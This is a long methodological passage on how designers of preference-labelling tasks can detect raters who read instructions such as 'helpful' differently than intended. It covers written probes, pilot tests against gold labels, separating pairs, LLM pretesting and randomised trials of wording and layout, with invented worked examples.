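Written questions can reach hundreds of raters, compared with tens for interviews and think-aloud sessions, because designers can put them on the labelling screen and don't need an interviewer. The answers are shorter, and nobody can ask raters to explain vague ones. But the larger sample lets designers find uncommon interpretations of the instructions and estimate how common each interpretation is. Most of the evidence comes from opinion surveys and image labelling, so applying it to preference data takes some inference.

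### Five kinds of written question

The examples below are invented. They use the bread pair, where the designers take "helpful" to mean "correctly solves the user's stated problem".

| Form | What the rater sees | How to code the answer | What a different reading looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open probe | "What did 'more helpful' mean to you here?" | By the meaning expressed, using codes from earlier interviews plus "other" | "It cheers the person up" |
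| Restatement | "Explain 'helpful' to a new rater without using the guidelines' words" | By what the rater kept, dropped and added | "Gives people everything they might need", with no mention of correctness |
| Case test | "One reply has nine good tips and one that makes things worse. Another has one good tip. Could the first be more helpful?" | Against an answer the designers wrote beforehand | A confident "yes" |
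| Written reason | "Mark the words that decided it and say why" | By the passage and the quality named | The rater marks the reassurance |
| Flag | A button for "the instructions don't settle this", with a comment box | By the rule that is missing | Usually nothing |

Open probes have been used the longest. Survey researchers have added them to ordinary interviews since 1966, and Behr and colleagues (2012) adapted them to online questionnaires, a method known as web probing. The respondent answers a survey question, clicks "next" and sees a question about that answer. Closed probes, which list possible meanings to tick, are less work for respondents, but according to the European Survey Research Association's *Online probing*, they depend on earlier qualitative studies such as interviews. They can also suggest a meaning the rater did not have in mind, as leading probes do in interviews.

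Raters can pass a restatement test by copying the guidelines, which is why the example forbids the official words. Copying helps less in a case test, because the rater has to apply the criterion to a situation the guidelines may not mention. Designers should first write their own answers separately, because they may find that they disagree. A fuller version of the case test has raters label real pairs that the designers have already labelled.

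Written reasons are most useful when they point to something specific. In *Challenges in annotations by humans and LLMs* (2026), a study of evaluative language, the researchers struggled to assess labels because they didn't know which part of each sentence the annotators had focused on. The researchers suggest having annotators mark the expression that led to each label. A rater who marks the line about everyone baking a few dense loaves tells the designers more than one who writes "B was more helpful".

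*From Noise to Nuance* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) also recommends asking annotators to explain their labels, but it is a position paper and does not test the practice. *In Search of Ambiguity* (Pradhan, Schaekermann and Lease, 2021) reviews two experiments with less encouraging results. In one, asking for justifications did not by itself make labels more accurate. In the other, workers justified their answers and then reconsidered them in light of an opposing argument, which improved accuracy, but less than spending the same money on extra labels did. However, accuracy is the wrong measure of whether justifications help detect misread instructions. A few written reasons could expose a misreading that extra labels from people who share it would only reinforce.

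Asking raters for their reasons can also change their choices, as the poster experiment showed, so it is safer to ask after the last pair of a session, without warning.

Raters can flag only the problems they notice. A rater who is sure that "helpful" means supportive has nothing to report, so a low number of flags is not evidence that the instructions are clear. A comment box lets raters explain the problems they do notice. Wan and colleagues note that annotators can sometimes only mark an uncertain case "unsure" or "neutral", which doesn't show designers what to fix. But requiring comments can produce unhelpful text. One early project that Pradhan and colleagues describe received so much of it that the project made feedback optional.

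### Web probing compared with interviews

In *Comparing Cognitive Interviewing and Online Probing*, Meitinger and Behr (2016) tested ten survey items about national pride on 20 German interviewees and 532 German web respondents. They probed each web respondent on only two items to limit the burden.

| | Interviews | Web probing |
|---|---|---|
| People probed on each item | 20 | 105–110 |
| Probes without a usable answer | Almost none | 10.5–31.4%, depending on the probe |
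| Average length of a usable answer | 47 words | 12 words |
| Types of problem found | 17 | 12 |
| Themes mentioned per person (three items) | 1.6–1.9 | 1.5–1.8 |

The interviews found more types of problem than the web survey, but the comparison favoured them because only the interviewers had invited people to point out flaws in the questions. In the interviews, 22% of the recorded problems came from remarks people made before any probe, and another 8% from follow-up questions the interviewer improvised. A web survey could catch some of these problems with an open comment box.

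The last row, on themes, matters more for detecting different readings. Themes are what people had in mind when they answered, whether or not they saw a problem with the question. A rater with a different reading typically has no complaint, so the reading would show up as a theme. Web respondents did almost as well as interviewees on themes.

The web survey also avoided a local bias because it drew on people from all over Germany. One item asked about pride in Germany's "fair and equal treatment of all groups in society". When asked which groups they had thought of, 70% of interviewees mentioned ethnic minorities, compared with 28% of web respondents. Meitinger and Behr suggest that this gap could arise because they recruited the interviewees around Mannheim, a city with many residents from migrant families. A lab that interviews raters from only one of a vendor's offices risks a similar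 bias. Some web respondents also mentioned age (12%) or gender (10%), which no interviewee did. Meitinger and Behr attribute this to the web survey's larger sample.

*Pretesting Survey Questions Via Web Probing* (Lenzner and Neuert, 2017) compared 20 interviews with answers from 508 web respondents on four survey items. Both methods led to the same revised wording for all four. The same two researchers analysed both sets of answers, which weakens the evidence from this agreement.

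The rates at which people misinterpreted a term are more informative, and they were similar in the interviews and on the web. When an item asked about the right to vote in "national elections", 55% of interviewees and 53% of web respondents thought of all sorts of elections. For "civil disobedience", 15% of interviewees and 12% of web respondents thought the term involved violence. However, 30% of interviewees said that term was unfamiliar, compared with only 5% of web respondents. Interviewees often said they were unsure before explaining what they thought it meant, whereas web respondents just gave the explanation. With 20 interviews, 15% is only three people, but the pattern suggests that web probes can measure a wrong interpretation even if they miss the hesitation before it.

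In three of the four items, misinterpretations also tended to push answers in one direction, so the errors don't cancel out in a larger sample. For example, people who thought mainly of local elections considered voting rights for long-term foreign residents more important.

On average, 14% of Lenzner and Neuert's web probes produced nothing usable. People skipped the question, wrote only a word or two, wrote something unintelligible, or copied definitions from the web. Suppose a lab asks 200 raters what "helpful" meant, loses 14% of the answers this way, and finds that 34 of the remaining 172 raters describe a supportive reading. The 95% confidence interval for the share with that reading is about 14% to 26%, much narrower than the 4% to 48% from three in 15 interviews. But the 28 missing answers add uncertainty that a larger sample won't remove. The supportive reading's share of all 200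 raters could be anywhere from 17%, if none of those 28 hold it, to 31%, if all of them do.

Asking many raters also compensates for shallow answers. By the formula used earlier for interviews, 172 written answers have a 97% chance of revealing a reading held by 10% of raters, even if only one in five of those raters reveals it. Fifteen interviews had a 54% chance, assuming that half of those raters would reveal it.

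### Workers who look for ambiguity before labelling starts

Designers can also ask workers to search for gaps in the instructions. Pradhan and colleagues tested a three-stage procedure on questions such as "Is there a dog in this image?" Workers first searched the web for images that the question didn't clearly cover and gave each a short tag, such as "toy dog". The researchers then decided which of these counted as dogs and added the decisions to the instructions. Finally, other workers labelled images using the new instructions.

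The search turned up meanings the researchers hadn't thought of. One worker tagged a picture of a Chihuahua "toy dog", and the researchers learned that the phrase also refers to small breeds. Another submitted a photograph of a man, which looked like spam until the researchers recognised him as the television personality Dog the Bounty Hunter. Some workers misread the search task itself and sent in ambiguous pictures that had nothing to do with dogs.

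The researchers gave each question two possible intended readings, one less intuitive than the other, to measure the effect on labels. The table shows the less intuitive reading of "Is there a dog?" and "Is there a toy dog?". For "Is there a fake dog?", it shows the more intuitive reading, which workers still found hardest. The last column averages all six tasks.

| Added to the instructions | Dog (wolves and foxes count) | Fake dog (means similar animals) | Toy dog (means small breeds) | All six tasks |
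|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 70% | 48% | 69% | 72% |
| Random example images | 66% | 59% | 79% | 78% |
| Ambiguous images | 90% | 69% | 89% | 86% |
| Tags for ambiguous cases | 91% | 79% | 91% | 89% |
| Both images and tags | 87% | 82% | 88% | 89% |

Some of this gain is unsurprising, because the test images included the kinds of case that the new instructions settled. But workers also improved on related cases. When the instructions showed a robot dog as a "no", accuracy rose from 22% to 100% on stuffed toys, which the instructions didn't mention. The study was small, with nine workers per image, and each image had a right answer that a sentence could explain. It is harder to show by example how raters should weigh criteria in a preference pair.

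The experiment also produced a clear case of workers misreading the tasks in the same way. With random examples, workers labelled only 42% of the ambiguous images correctly on both the dog and the fake dog tasks, and the majority vote of nine workers was wrong.

In *Sprout*, Bragg, Mausam and Weld (2018) built a tool that gathers similar feedback using items workers have already tried to label. When workers disagree about an item, the tool asks other workers whether the instructions leave it ambiguous. Those who say yes write a rule that would settle it, and those who say no give the correct answer and explain it, which turns the item into a test question for future workers. Sometimes several workers called an item unambiguous but gave conflicting answers. Bragg and colleagues treat these items as ambiguous too, since the workers had probably interpreted the instructions differently. This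 could catch raters who are confident in different readings and so wouldn't flag the item, but it can't catch a misreading that everyone shares, because their answers would match.

Bragg and colleagues did not measure whether the tool improved later labels, because the 11 people who used it to write instructions had no common standard of accuracy. Each had their own idea of what should count as a car or a travel website. Two experts ranked the instructions by how many ambiguities they addressed. On the car task, both ranked those written with the tool higher than those written without worker feedback, by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, but the difference could easily be chance (p = 0.11). They found no difference on the travel task. *Prototype tasks* (2017) provides better evidence that feedback helps. In its field experiment, workers tried a few sample tasks and commented on them, and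 the revised tasks produced better work than the originals.

For preference data, designers could ask raters to find or write a pair of replies that the instructions don't rank. A rater might submit a correct but cold reply and a kind one with a small mistake, a separating pair the designers may not have thought of.

### Language models as first readers

Language models can check draft instructions before raters see them. *LLMs for survey pretesting* (2026) tested this on 20 survey questions with planted problems and seven ordinary ones. The best set-up, in which a model simulated a cognitive interview, found 75% of the planted problems with few false alarms. Checking a 20-question survey took less than an hour and cost a few dollars. But results depended heavily on the prompt and the model, and planted problems may be easier to spot than natural ones.

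In Roberts, Sturgis and colleagues' *Survey question evaluation at scale* (2026), GPT-4 applied a standard checklist to 118 draft questions written by students. It flagged fewer problems than the students themselves, who flagged fewer than an expert. GPT-4 is now an old model, so its score matters less than the fact that it erred by passing questions that people found faulty.

Another approach is to have several models label real items and look for disagreement. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) found that different annotators, human and machine, tend to disagree on the same texts, and proposes using disagreement among models to choose texts for people to review. He, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree*, used this method to improve a codebook for classifying what tutors say. Six models labelled 6,595 utterances, and the researchers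 scored the disagreement on each as

D = −Σ p_c log₂ p_c / log₂ n,

where p_c is the share of models choosing label c and n is the number of models. The score is 0 when all agree and 1 when all choose different labels. A preference pair has only two options, so six models split three to three would score just 0.39, and designers would need to set their threshold accordingly.

Experts then labelled some of the disputed utterances and explained their reasoning, and a model used their explanations to rewrite the codebook. Models using this version matched the experts' labels 64.9% of the time, compared with 57.8% for a version that experts had refined over six months. He and colleagues measured only how well models followed the codebooks, so the rewritten codebook might not help human raters.

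Models can also show how much the written instructions leave out, because a model can be given only the guidelines, without the briefing that vendors often give their raters. *Repurposing Annotation Guidelines to Instruct LLM Annotators* (2025) argues that any need for such training points to deficiencies in the guidelines.

When models give different answers based on the same instructions, or one of them points out an undefined term, designers can check whether the text really allows more than one reading. Such results are useful hints even if no rater has the same problem. Agreement among models is much weaker evidence that the instructions are clear. A model processes the whole document, while raters tend to skip instructions they think they don't need. Models may also have learned what labs usually mean by "helpful" from similar guidelines, in which case their agreement with the designers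 is not independent evidence.

A model can interpret a task very consistently and still differ from people. In *Reliable but Design-Sensitive*, Reiter, Kern and colleagues (2026) had seven models label 3,000 tweets for offensive language and hate speech. The median kappa was 0.91 when the same model repeated the same task, and 0.76 when the researchers changed the task's layout. Agreement with the majority of human labellers was only 0.54.

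Asking a model to play many different raters doesn't solve the problem either. Bafna, MacComas and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLM-Simulated Respondents Pre-Test Survey Questions?*, simulated 1,271 residents of the Baltimore area and predicted their answers to 22 new survey questions before the real survey began. The simulation ranked the questions by average answer fairly well (correlation 0.71), but its answers varied less than people's (average variance 0.06 compared with 0.10). A simulation that understates differences between people could easily miss that raters read an instruction in different ways. Bafna and colleagues deliberately did not examine whether respondents understand a question as intended. *Exploring LLMs for Automated Pre-Testing of Cross-Cultural Surveys* (2025) adds that models often lack the cultural nuance to represent people outside Western countries, which is a serious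 limitation if a lab's raters live there.

### AI interviewers and chatbot-written answers

Models can also ask follow-up questions, which an ordinary web probe can't. Barari, Angbazo and colleagues (2025) ran an experiment with 1,800 people in which chatbots asked respondents to elaborate and sorted their open answers into categories during the conversation. *AI Interviews Deepen Survey Responses But May Also Shape Opinions*, from the OSU Democracy Institute, describes another experiment, in which 2,243 Americans discussed immigration or tariffs. Some talked to a chatbot that could ask up to three follow-up questions. It drew out more information than a standard survey did, but the conversation may also have influenced their views. A chatbot that asks a rater three questions about "helpful" could similarly change how the rater interprets the word, so designers should collect the labels they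 want to explain before the conversation starts.

Labs may not need a model to code the answers. At 12 words each, 900 answers come to about 11,000 words, which two people can read in a day. One of Lumley's essay raters produced about as much while thinking aloud about 24 texts. If a lab uses a model, Reiter and colleagues' results are a reason to have people code a sample independently, since the model's categories may depend on how the lab sets up the task.

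A more serious problem is that raters may use a chatbot to write their answers. In Lenzner and Neuert's survey, which ran in 2014, people who pasted in definitions were easy to spot. A chatbot can now produce a fluent, specific answer that a coder would accept as usable. If the rater pastes in the guidelines and asks what "helpful" means, the answer will probably match the official definition, and the designers will conclude that the rater understood it. It is unclear how many raters would do this, but those who fear losing work over a wrong answer have a good reason to.

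A ban on chatbots is hard to enforce when raters work at home. Designers can make chatbots less useful by asking for a few words about a passage the rater has just marked, and by not rewarding long answers. They can also record whether text was typed or pasted, although a rater can retype a chatbot's answer. Comparing a rater's written answers with their choices is a better check, as it is in interviews, but it fails if the chatbot also chose the responses. The rater's definition and labels would then agree, but neither would show how the rater reads the instructions. Short live interviews with some raters, about pairs they haven't seen before, would help detect this chatbot use.

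## Pilot tests against the designers' own labels

In a pilot test, designers and raters label the same small set of pairs, and the designers compare the results before paying for the full dataset. Unlike interviews and written questions, a pilot tests what raters choose rather than what they say about the instructions, so they can't pass it by reciting the guidelines. It can also reveal an interpretation that all the raters share but the designers don't, because it compares raters with the designers rather than with each other. But it shows only where the two groups' labels differ on the tested pairs, not why they differ.

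### The steps of a pilot

1. Two or more designers label the same pairs without talking to each other. If they often disagree, they don't yet share an intended reading.
2. They discuss the pairs on which they differed and settle on an answer where they can. The settled answers become the gold labels.
3. They write down the rule behind those answers. A colleague who missed the discussion then labels the pairs using only the text. If the colleague's answers differ, part of the intended reading is still in the designers' heads.
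4. A small group of raters from the production pool labels the pairs on the normal screen, with the normal briefing and no hints.
5. The designers compare the labels pair by pair and ask some raters about the pairs where most of them rejected the gold label.
6. The designers revise the instructions and repeat the test with new pairs. New raters are better too, since the first group has already learned something about what the designers want.

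*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* (2023), a survey of how researchers build text datasets, recommends a similar order. Project managers or experts run the first rounds, and the intended annotators then continue until no questions remain. The survey also warns that managers may rely on knowledge they never wrote down, which is why an uninvolved colleague joins at step 3.

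Published pilots are often smaller than this. In *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026), a benchmark of AI advice, two raters score the same ten responses from 0 to 3, then discuss any scores that differ by two points or more. The round is ungraded, which gives raters less reason to hide their confusion. But if reading the instructions differently changes one label in ten, a random sample of ten responses has a 35% chance of missing every affected response.

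*Can LLM Annotators Match Human Consistency?* (2026) used about 50 pilot samples and revised its guidelines before five people labelled each item. The paper argues that the remaining disagreement didn't come from unclear guidelines, because all five people chose different labels only about 1% of the time. That low rate doesn't rule out people reading the guidelines in two different ways, because an item would get only two labels if three people held one reading and two held the other.

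Rising agreement during a pilot is also hard to interpret. In *Annotating Errors in English Learners' Written Language Production* (2025), two annotators with teaching experience labelled three batches, discussing their disagreements and updating the guidelines after each. Agreement rose on every measure, most of all on the part of the task whose guidelines they had largely rewritten. The rewrite probably helped, but the two had also learned each other's views during the pilot. Two new annotators working only from the final version would have tested the guidelines better.

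### How OpenAI trained its second group of summary raters

The best-documented example on preference data comes from OpenAI. After raters rewarded copied sentences in 2019, the company changed how it worked with raters on its next summarisation project, which *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) describes in detail.

The researchers began by comparing many summaries themselves. They hired a few raters to do the same, discussed their disagreements, and only then drafted instructions for a larger group. New raters went through paid training on a shared set of comparisons. On some of these, they immediately saw which summary the researchers had chosen and why. The researchers kept the raters who were fast enough and agreed with them often enough.

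During the main collection, raters first wrote down what they understood from each summary before they saw the original post. This revealed ambiguities that a reader who already knew the story might have missed. They then compared the summaries on a nine-point scale. Between 10% and 20% of each rater's comparisons came from a shared pool, and the researchers used disagreements in that pool as feedback. Raters could ask questions in a chat room, during office hours and sometimes on video calls. The researchers labelled some comparisons themselves throughout the project and dismissed the raters who performed worst.

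| Who agreed with whom | Comparisons | Agreement rate |
|---|---|---|
| Raters with researchers | Two summaries from the same model | 77% ± 2 |
| Researchers with each other | Two summaries from the same model | 73% ± 4 |
| Raters with researchers | Estimate for all the training data | 73% ± 3 |
| Raters with each other | All the training data | 72% |
| Researchers who had discussed the comparisons | Not specified | About 95% |

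In 2019, raters agreed with researchers on summaries much less often than researchers agreed with each other. This time there was no such gap. The last row suggests that researchers could settle much of their disagreement by talking, which is a good reason to discuss gold labels before using them to judge anyone else.

The preference for copying also changed in the second project, where simple copying did poorly on Reddit posts. On news articles, raters still preferred the opening sentences to the human summaries, so the researchers checked 143 of these judgements and looked closely at 20 in which the opening sentences had won by at least three points. In 13 of the 20, the human summary left out a key point, often because its author had assumed that readers would see the headline. In ten, it included information that wasn't in the article. The researchers concluded that the raters were mostly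 right. Some of the 2019 raters' preference for copied news may therefore have been reasonable too, and a mismatch in a pilot may mean that the gold label is wrong.

It isn't clear which of OpenAI's changes made the difference. Feedback may have taught raters what the researchers meant, while the agreement threshold and the dismissals changed who did the labelling. The project had no comparison group that received the same instructions without feedback or selection. A team that wants to know whether its instructions work should record each rater's choices before giving any feedback, including the choices of raters it later drops.

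The written instructions probably had a limited effect on agreement. They listed six qualities of a good summary, roughly in order of importance, but said there were no "hard and fast rules" for trading them off. Raters were supposed to learn the trade-offs through practice and feedback. Another team that gave new raters only the written instructions might get much lower agreement.

Stiennon and colleagues also worried about *labeler drift*, a gradual change in the criteria that raters apply. They therefore included comparisons between human summaries and summaries from one unchanging model in most batches. If raters started to prefer one source more often than before, their criteria had probably changed. The share of comparisons that each source won stayed roughly constant. This check can't reveal whether raters have read the instructions differently than the designers intended from the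 start, and it can miss a change in how much raters value a quality that both sources have equally.

### Why random pairs hide a different reading

A 77% agreement rate does not rule out a shared misreading, because two readings of the instructions usually favour the same response. In the earlier worked example, people choose the response their own reading favours 82% of the time, and the two readings conflict on one pair in ten. If all raters hold the reading the designers did not intend, their agreement with the designers drops only from 70% to 66%.

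The usual formula for sample size gives the number of judgements needed to detect such a drop. If p₀ is the agreement rate under the intended reading and p₁ the rate with the other reading, then

n = [1.96√(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84√(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₀ − p₁)².

The constants correspond to a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting a real drop, known as 80% power.

| Share of raters with the other reading | Agreement on random pairs | Random judgements needed | Agreement on separating pairs | Separating judgements needed |
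|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 69% | About 11,000 | 58% | About 115 |
| 60% | 68% | About 2,700 | 46% | About 30 |
| 100% | 66% | About 1,000 | 30% | About 10 |

When all raters share the same unintended reading, using pairs on which the two readings give different answers reduces the number of judgements needed about a hundredfold. With ten judgements on such pairs, four or fewer would match the designers' labels about 5% of the time if raters held the intended reading and 85% of the time if they held the other one.

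These numbers depend on three assumptions. The first is that the designers know the normal agreement rate is 70%. If they have to estimate it from their own labels, they need about 2,000 random judgements from each group, or about 23 on separating pairs. The second is that the judgements are independent. Ten answers from one rater, or ten raters' answers to one pair, don't count as ten independent judgements. The third is that people follow their readings of the instructions equally closely on all pairs, though separating pairs may well be harder because each response has something in its favour.

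Even with a larger random sample, a drop in agreement from 70% to 66% could have causes other than a different reading of the instructions. Raters who interpret the instructions as intended but follow them 76% of the time instead of 82% would produce the same drop. The two explanations are easier to tell apart on separating pairs. Raters who are careless and guess will agree with the designers half the time, so agreement well below 50% suggests that raters are following a different rule or lack relevant knowledge.

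Designers also need fewer judgements if they first discuss the gold labels and correct their own mistakes. Raters with the intended reading then match the labels 82% of the time and raters with the other reading 76%, so designers can detect a shared misreading with about 300 random judgements instead of 1,000.

By this calculation, a misreading that affected one comparison in ten would have lowered agreement by about four points. OpenAI's agreement rates couldn't have ruled that out, because the researchers' figure alone had a margin of four points.

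The same problem affects teams that use a pilot to select raters. *PLLuM* (2025), a paper on a family of Polish language models, required all raters to rate and rank 100 gold-labelled samples before working on its preference data. Raters received individual reports and discussed their errors in groups, and only those who agreed with the experts often enough moved on to the real data. If those 100 samples were ordinary pairs like the ones in this example, the expected scores for the two readings would be 82 and 76, and chance would move each rater's score by about four points. Many raters with a different reading would pass, and some with the intended one would fail.

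### Building pairs that separate the readings

To build separating pairs, designers need to know which readings they are looking for. Interviews and written questions can supply candidates, and so can the designers' own guesses. For each one, the designers find or write pairs on which it conflicts with the intended reading. If "helpful" means "correctly solves the user's stated problem", the pairs could look like this:

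| Suspected reading | Response the intended reading favours | Response the suspected reading favours |
|---|---|---|
| Supportive | Correct but curt | Kind, with advice that makes things worse |
| Informative | One fix that works | Ten facts about the topic and no fix |
| Actionable | A correct account of what to change, without steps | Clear steps that don't solve the problem |
| Longer | Short and correct | Long, repeating a wrong diagnosis |

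Kind answers tend to be long, so a rater who chooses them might be responding to the kindness or the length. In half of the pairs for "supportive", the kind answer should be the shorter one. The mistakes should be obvious to anyone, unlike the bread tip about adding flour, or the test will measure what raters know about baking. Two designers should label the finished pairs without knowing which reading each pair was built to test, and discard any pair they label differently.

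The test also needs ordinary pairs in which the correct answer is the kinder and fuller one. A rater who gets these right but repeatedly chooses kind, wrong answers on the separating pairs is probably reading "helpful" as "supportive". A rater who does badly on both kinds of pair may be careless or confused.

These pairs are almost the opposite of the test questions that labs use to check effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, recommend mixing in tens of questions, or up to a hundred, with near-certain answers. They select these questions by running a reward model over preference pairs and keeping those it is most confident about, perhaps with a final check by experts. In their experiment with 90 raters, mistakes on these questions were a better sign of poor work elsewhere than failures to follow explicit instructions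 such as "Please select the first option".

That makes sense for catching people who guess, since a wrong answer to an uncertain question proves little. But if readings of the instructions conflict on a pair and earlier raters were split, the pair will tend to look uncertain, and the method will leave it out. If earlier raters all shared a misreading, the reward model may be confident in the wrong answer, and the test would then penalise people who understood the instructions. Liu and colleagues also advise making test questions look like the rest of the work so that raters don't treat them differently, and that advice does apply here.

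A set of only separating pairs would misrepresent the data. Two of the researchers whom Harvey and colleagues interviewed stressed that gold labels should represent the concept a project wants to measure, because unrepresentative ones systematically miss problems. But *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* advises filling pilots with corner cases and difficult items to avoid big changes to the guidelines later. Designers can do both by keeping a set of separating pairs, to test whether raters hold a suspected reading, and a separate random sample, to estimate how often that reading would change a label.

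Constructed pairs can miss a reading that nobody suspected. For example, a rater who takes "helpful" to mean "sounds like an expert" may choose the intended response in every row of the table. The random set might reveal such a reading if several raters judge each pair. Suppose ten raters judge each pair and the gold labels are settled. If the raters share a reading that favors the opposite response on some pairs, six or more of them would reject the gold label on about 98% of those pairs. Independent slips would produce that many rejections on fewer than 1% of the other pairs. In a random set of 50 pairs, about five would then stand out, although the average agreement rate would barely change. The designers could ask raters about those five pairs, much as OpenAI's researchers looked into the news summaries that had lost badly.

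Comparing raters' labels with the designers' own in a pilot reveals a different interpretation of the instructions only if most raters share it and it changes labels fairly often. If an interpretation changes one label in 100, a random set of 50 response pairs has a 61% chance of containing none that reveal it. Raters can also make the same error while reading the instructions as intended, because a well-hidden mistake in a response can fool almost everyone.

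### Trials of different wordings

Designers can also test the instructions by randomly assigning raters to different versions. Because the groups of raters differ only by chance, a reliable difference in their labels must come from the instructions or the labelling screen. This avoids the problem in OpenAI's project, where the raters and their training changed together.

In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 60 people to three versions of a hate speech task, and everyone labelled the same 200 tweets.

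| Instructions | Agreement rate | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Asked whether they personally felt the post was hateful | 74% | 0.20 |
| Asked whether the post met the criteria for hate speech, with a short definition | 73% | 0.15 |
| Asked the same question, with detailed guidelines | 94% | 0.78 |

People who received only the short definition agreed with one another no more than people who were asked for their own opinion, and the two groups tended to disagree about the same tweets. Röttger and colleagues infer that people with little guidance fall back on their personal views. If the same holds for preference data, adding one line that defines "helpful" as "correctly solves the user's stated problem" may change very little. The detailed guidelines led people to apply a common standard, though not necessarily the one the researchers intended.

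In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) found that the question people are asked can affect the preferences they report. They showed people pairs of short routes in a simple driving game. One rule for comparing routes counts the points collected along the way, and another measures how close the driver's decisions came to the best possible ones. The two rules conflict when a driver collects a coin but moves away from the goal. The researchers knew how many points each move earned, so they could calculate which route each rule favoured. Designers who work with text rarely have such an exact definition of each interpretation.

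Nine people answered each version of the question. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved choices slightly closer to those that counting points would give. Asking "Which path reflects better decision-making?" had no statistically significant effect on choices. Even so, the researchers more often learned a reward that produced near-optimal driving when they used the targeted questions. With such small effects and so few people, this is only modest evidence that a few words can affect what a model learns.

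New wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that sent the car to random places, the researchers asked, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" They hoped people would consider where the car ended up as well as the points collected on the way, but the only statistically significant shift was towards the rule about good decisions. A revised instruction therefore needs its own pilot, even if it looks like an obvious improvement.

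Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also tried teaching people a rule directly, which worked well when the test used the same game. In a different game, about a spaceship, people trained to count points still followed that rule more closely than an untrained group, but training in the harder rule about decisions had no measurable effect. The researchers suspect fatigue, and people already leaned towards that rule without training. Designers who retrain raters on pilot pairs should test them afterwards on other kinds of prompt.

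### Trials of different layouts and formats

Screen layout can change the labels even when the definitions are identical. In the hate-speech experiment mentioned at the start, Kern, Eckman and colleagues (*Annotation Sensitivity*, 2023) randomly assigned 917 people to five layouts. Everyone read the same tutorial and could reopen the definitions at any time. Each layout produced three sets of labels for the same 3,000 tweets.

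| Layout | Marked offensive | Marked hate speech |
|---|---|---|
| Both questions on one screen | 51.6% | 26.8% |
| Two screens per tweet, hate speech first | 58.8% | 29.6% |
| Two screens per tweet, offensive language first | 58.5% | 28.2% |
| All tweets for hate speech, then all for offensive language | 54.4% | 33.5% |
| All tweets for offensive language, then all for hate speech | 59.0% | 31.8% |

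The single screen produced the fewest labels of both kinds. It let people tick both categories, but the layout may have led some to read the task as choosing only the one that fitted best. When people went through all the tweets twice, they marked each category more often if it came first. Kern and colleagues suggest that people were tired by the second round.

The researchers trained a separate copy of BERT, a small language model, on the labels from each layout and tested all five on a mixture of labels. For offensive language, balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to both classes, ranged from 77.2% for the single-screen model to 80.2% for the best one. The models also disagreed about some tweets, with alphas from 0.68 to 0.90 between their predictions. So the layout affected the models, but not dramatically. Models did no better on labels from their own layout than on the others,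 which suggests they hadn't learned five clearly different rules. The experiment had no gold labels, so it can't show which layout came closest to the intended reading. A lab could find out by including pairs that the designers have labelled.

Raters can provide preference data by comparing two responses or by scoring each one separately. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students judge 720 pairs from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. The same students judged the same pairs in both formats, at different times. The researchers left "quality" undefined to encourage personal interpretations.

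Students agreed with each other at similar rates in the two formats. They gave the same verdict (A, B or no preference) on 59% of pairs when comparing responses and on 54% when the researchers worked out the preference from separate scores. But each student's two verdicts on a pair matched only 60% of the time. The pairs that caused strong disagreement overlapped by only about 25% between the formats.

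Dsouza and Kovatchev conclude that the formats may measure different things, or different aspects of the same thing. That is possible, since a person who scores a reply alone may ask whether it is good enough, and notice its tone only when a warmer reply appears beside it. But people also change their answers when the format stays the same. In the studies discussed earlier, people who saw the same pair twice repeated their choice about 70% of the time. Without a group that rated the same pairs twice in one format, it's hard to say how much of the mismatch comes from the format.

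### How often teams run pilots

Most papers that introduce datasets don't mention a pilot. *Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* examined 591 papers that introduced text datasets, about half of which used human annotators. Of those, 22% mentioned a pilot study, 10% reported refining their guidelines or categories, and 9% reported using questions with known answers. By comparison, 52% reported agreement between annotators. Some teams may have run pilots without reporting them, but the sample favoured popular datasets from leading conferences, which may have had better quality control than most.

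A more recent audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), suggests that reporting is still patchy. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from papers published between 2018 and 2025. Papers gave the number of items labelled for 86% of tasks, but mentioned annotator training for only 18.7% and released guidelines for 34.1%. Reporting was worse when people judged the output of AI models than when they helped build a dataset.

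Both surveys cover academic papers, and neither shows how often AI companies pilot their instructions before buying preference data. When a paper does report a pilot, it often gives only the final agreement rate. To judge whether raters understood the instructions, readers also need to know how the designers chose the pairs, how many raters they dropped, and how often raters agreed with the designers' labels before any feedback.

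## Inferring each rater's rule from the labels

Designers can use the labels raters give in a pilot to infer what each rater was rewarding, as well as to measure how often each rater matched the gold labels. If a rater keeps choosing the warmer response, whether or not it is correct, a statistical model can detect that pattern. Designers then don't have to ask raters for their reasons, which people often report inaccurately.

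### Weights from one rater's choices

The simplest model is a logistic regression on the differences between the two responses:

P(rater chooses the first response) = σ(b_C·C + b_W·W + b_L·L).

The designers code C as 1 if only the first response is correct, −1 if only the second is, and 0 if both or neither are. They code W and L the same way for warmth and length, and the regression estimates the weights b_C, b_W and b_L. If "helpful" means "correctly solves the user's stated problem", a rater who reads it as intended should have a large b_C and small b_W and b_L.

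In this invented example, three raters each label 200 pairs. Each pair has one correct response, which may also be the warmer one, the longer one, both or neither. Each of these four combinations occurs 50 times. The first four rows of the table show how often each rater chose the correct response.

| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct response is warmer and longer | 43 of 50 | 44 of 50 | 27 of 50 |
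| Warmer and shorter | 41 | 42 | 24 |
| Colder and longer | 41 | 13 | 26 |
| Colder and shorter, as in the bread pair | 40 | 10 | 25 |
| Agreement with gold labels | 82.5% | 54.5% | 51% |
| Weight on correctness | 1.56 | 0.30 | 0.04 |
| Weight on warmth | 0.11 | 1.52 | 0.00 |
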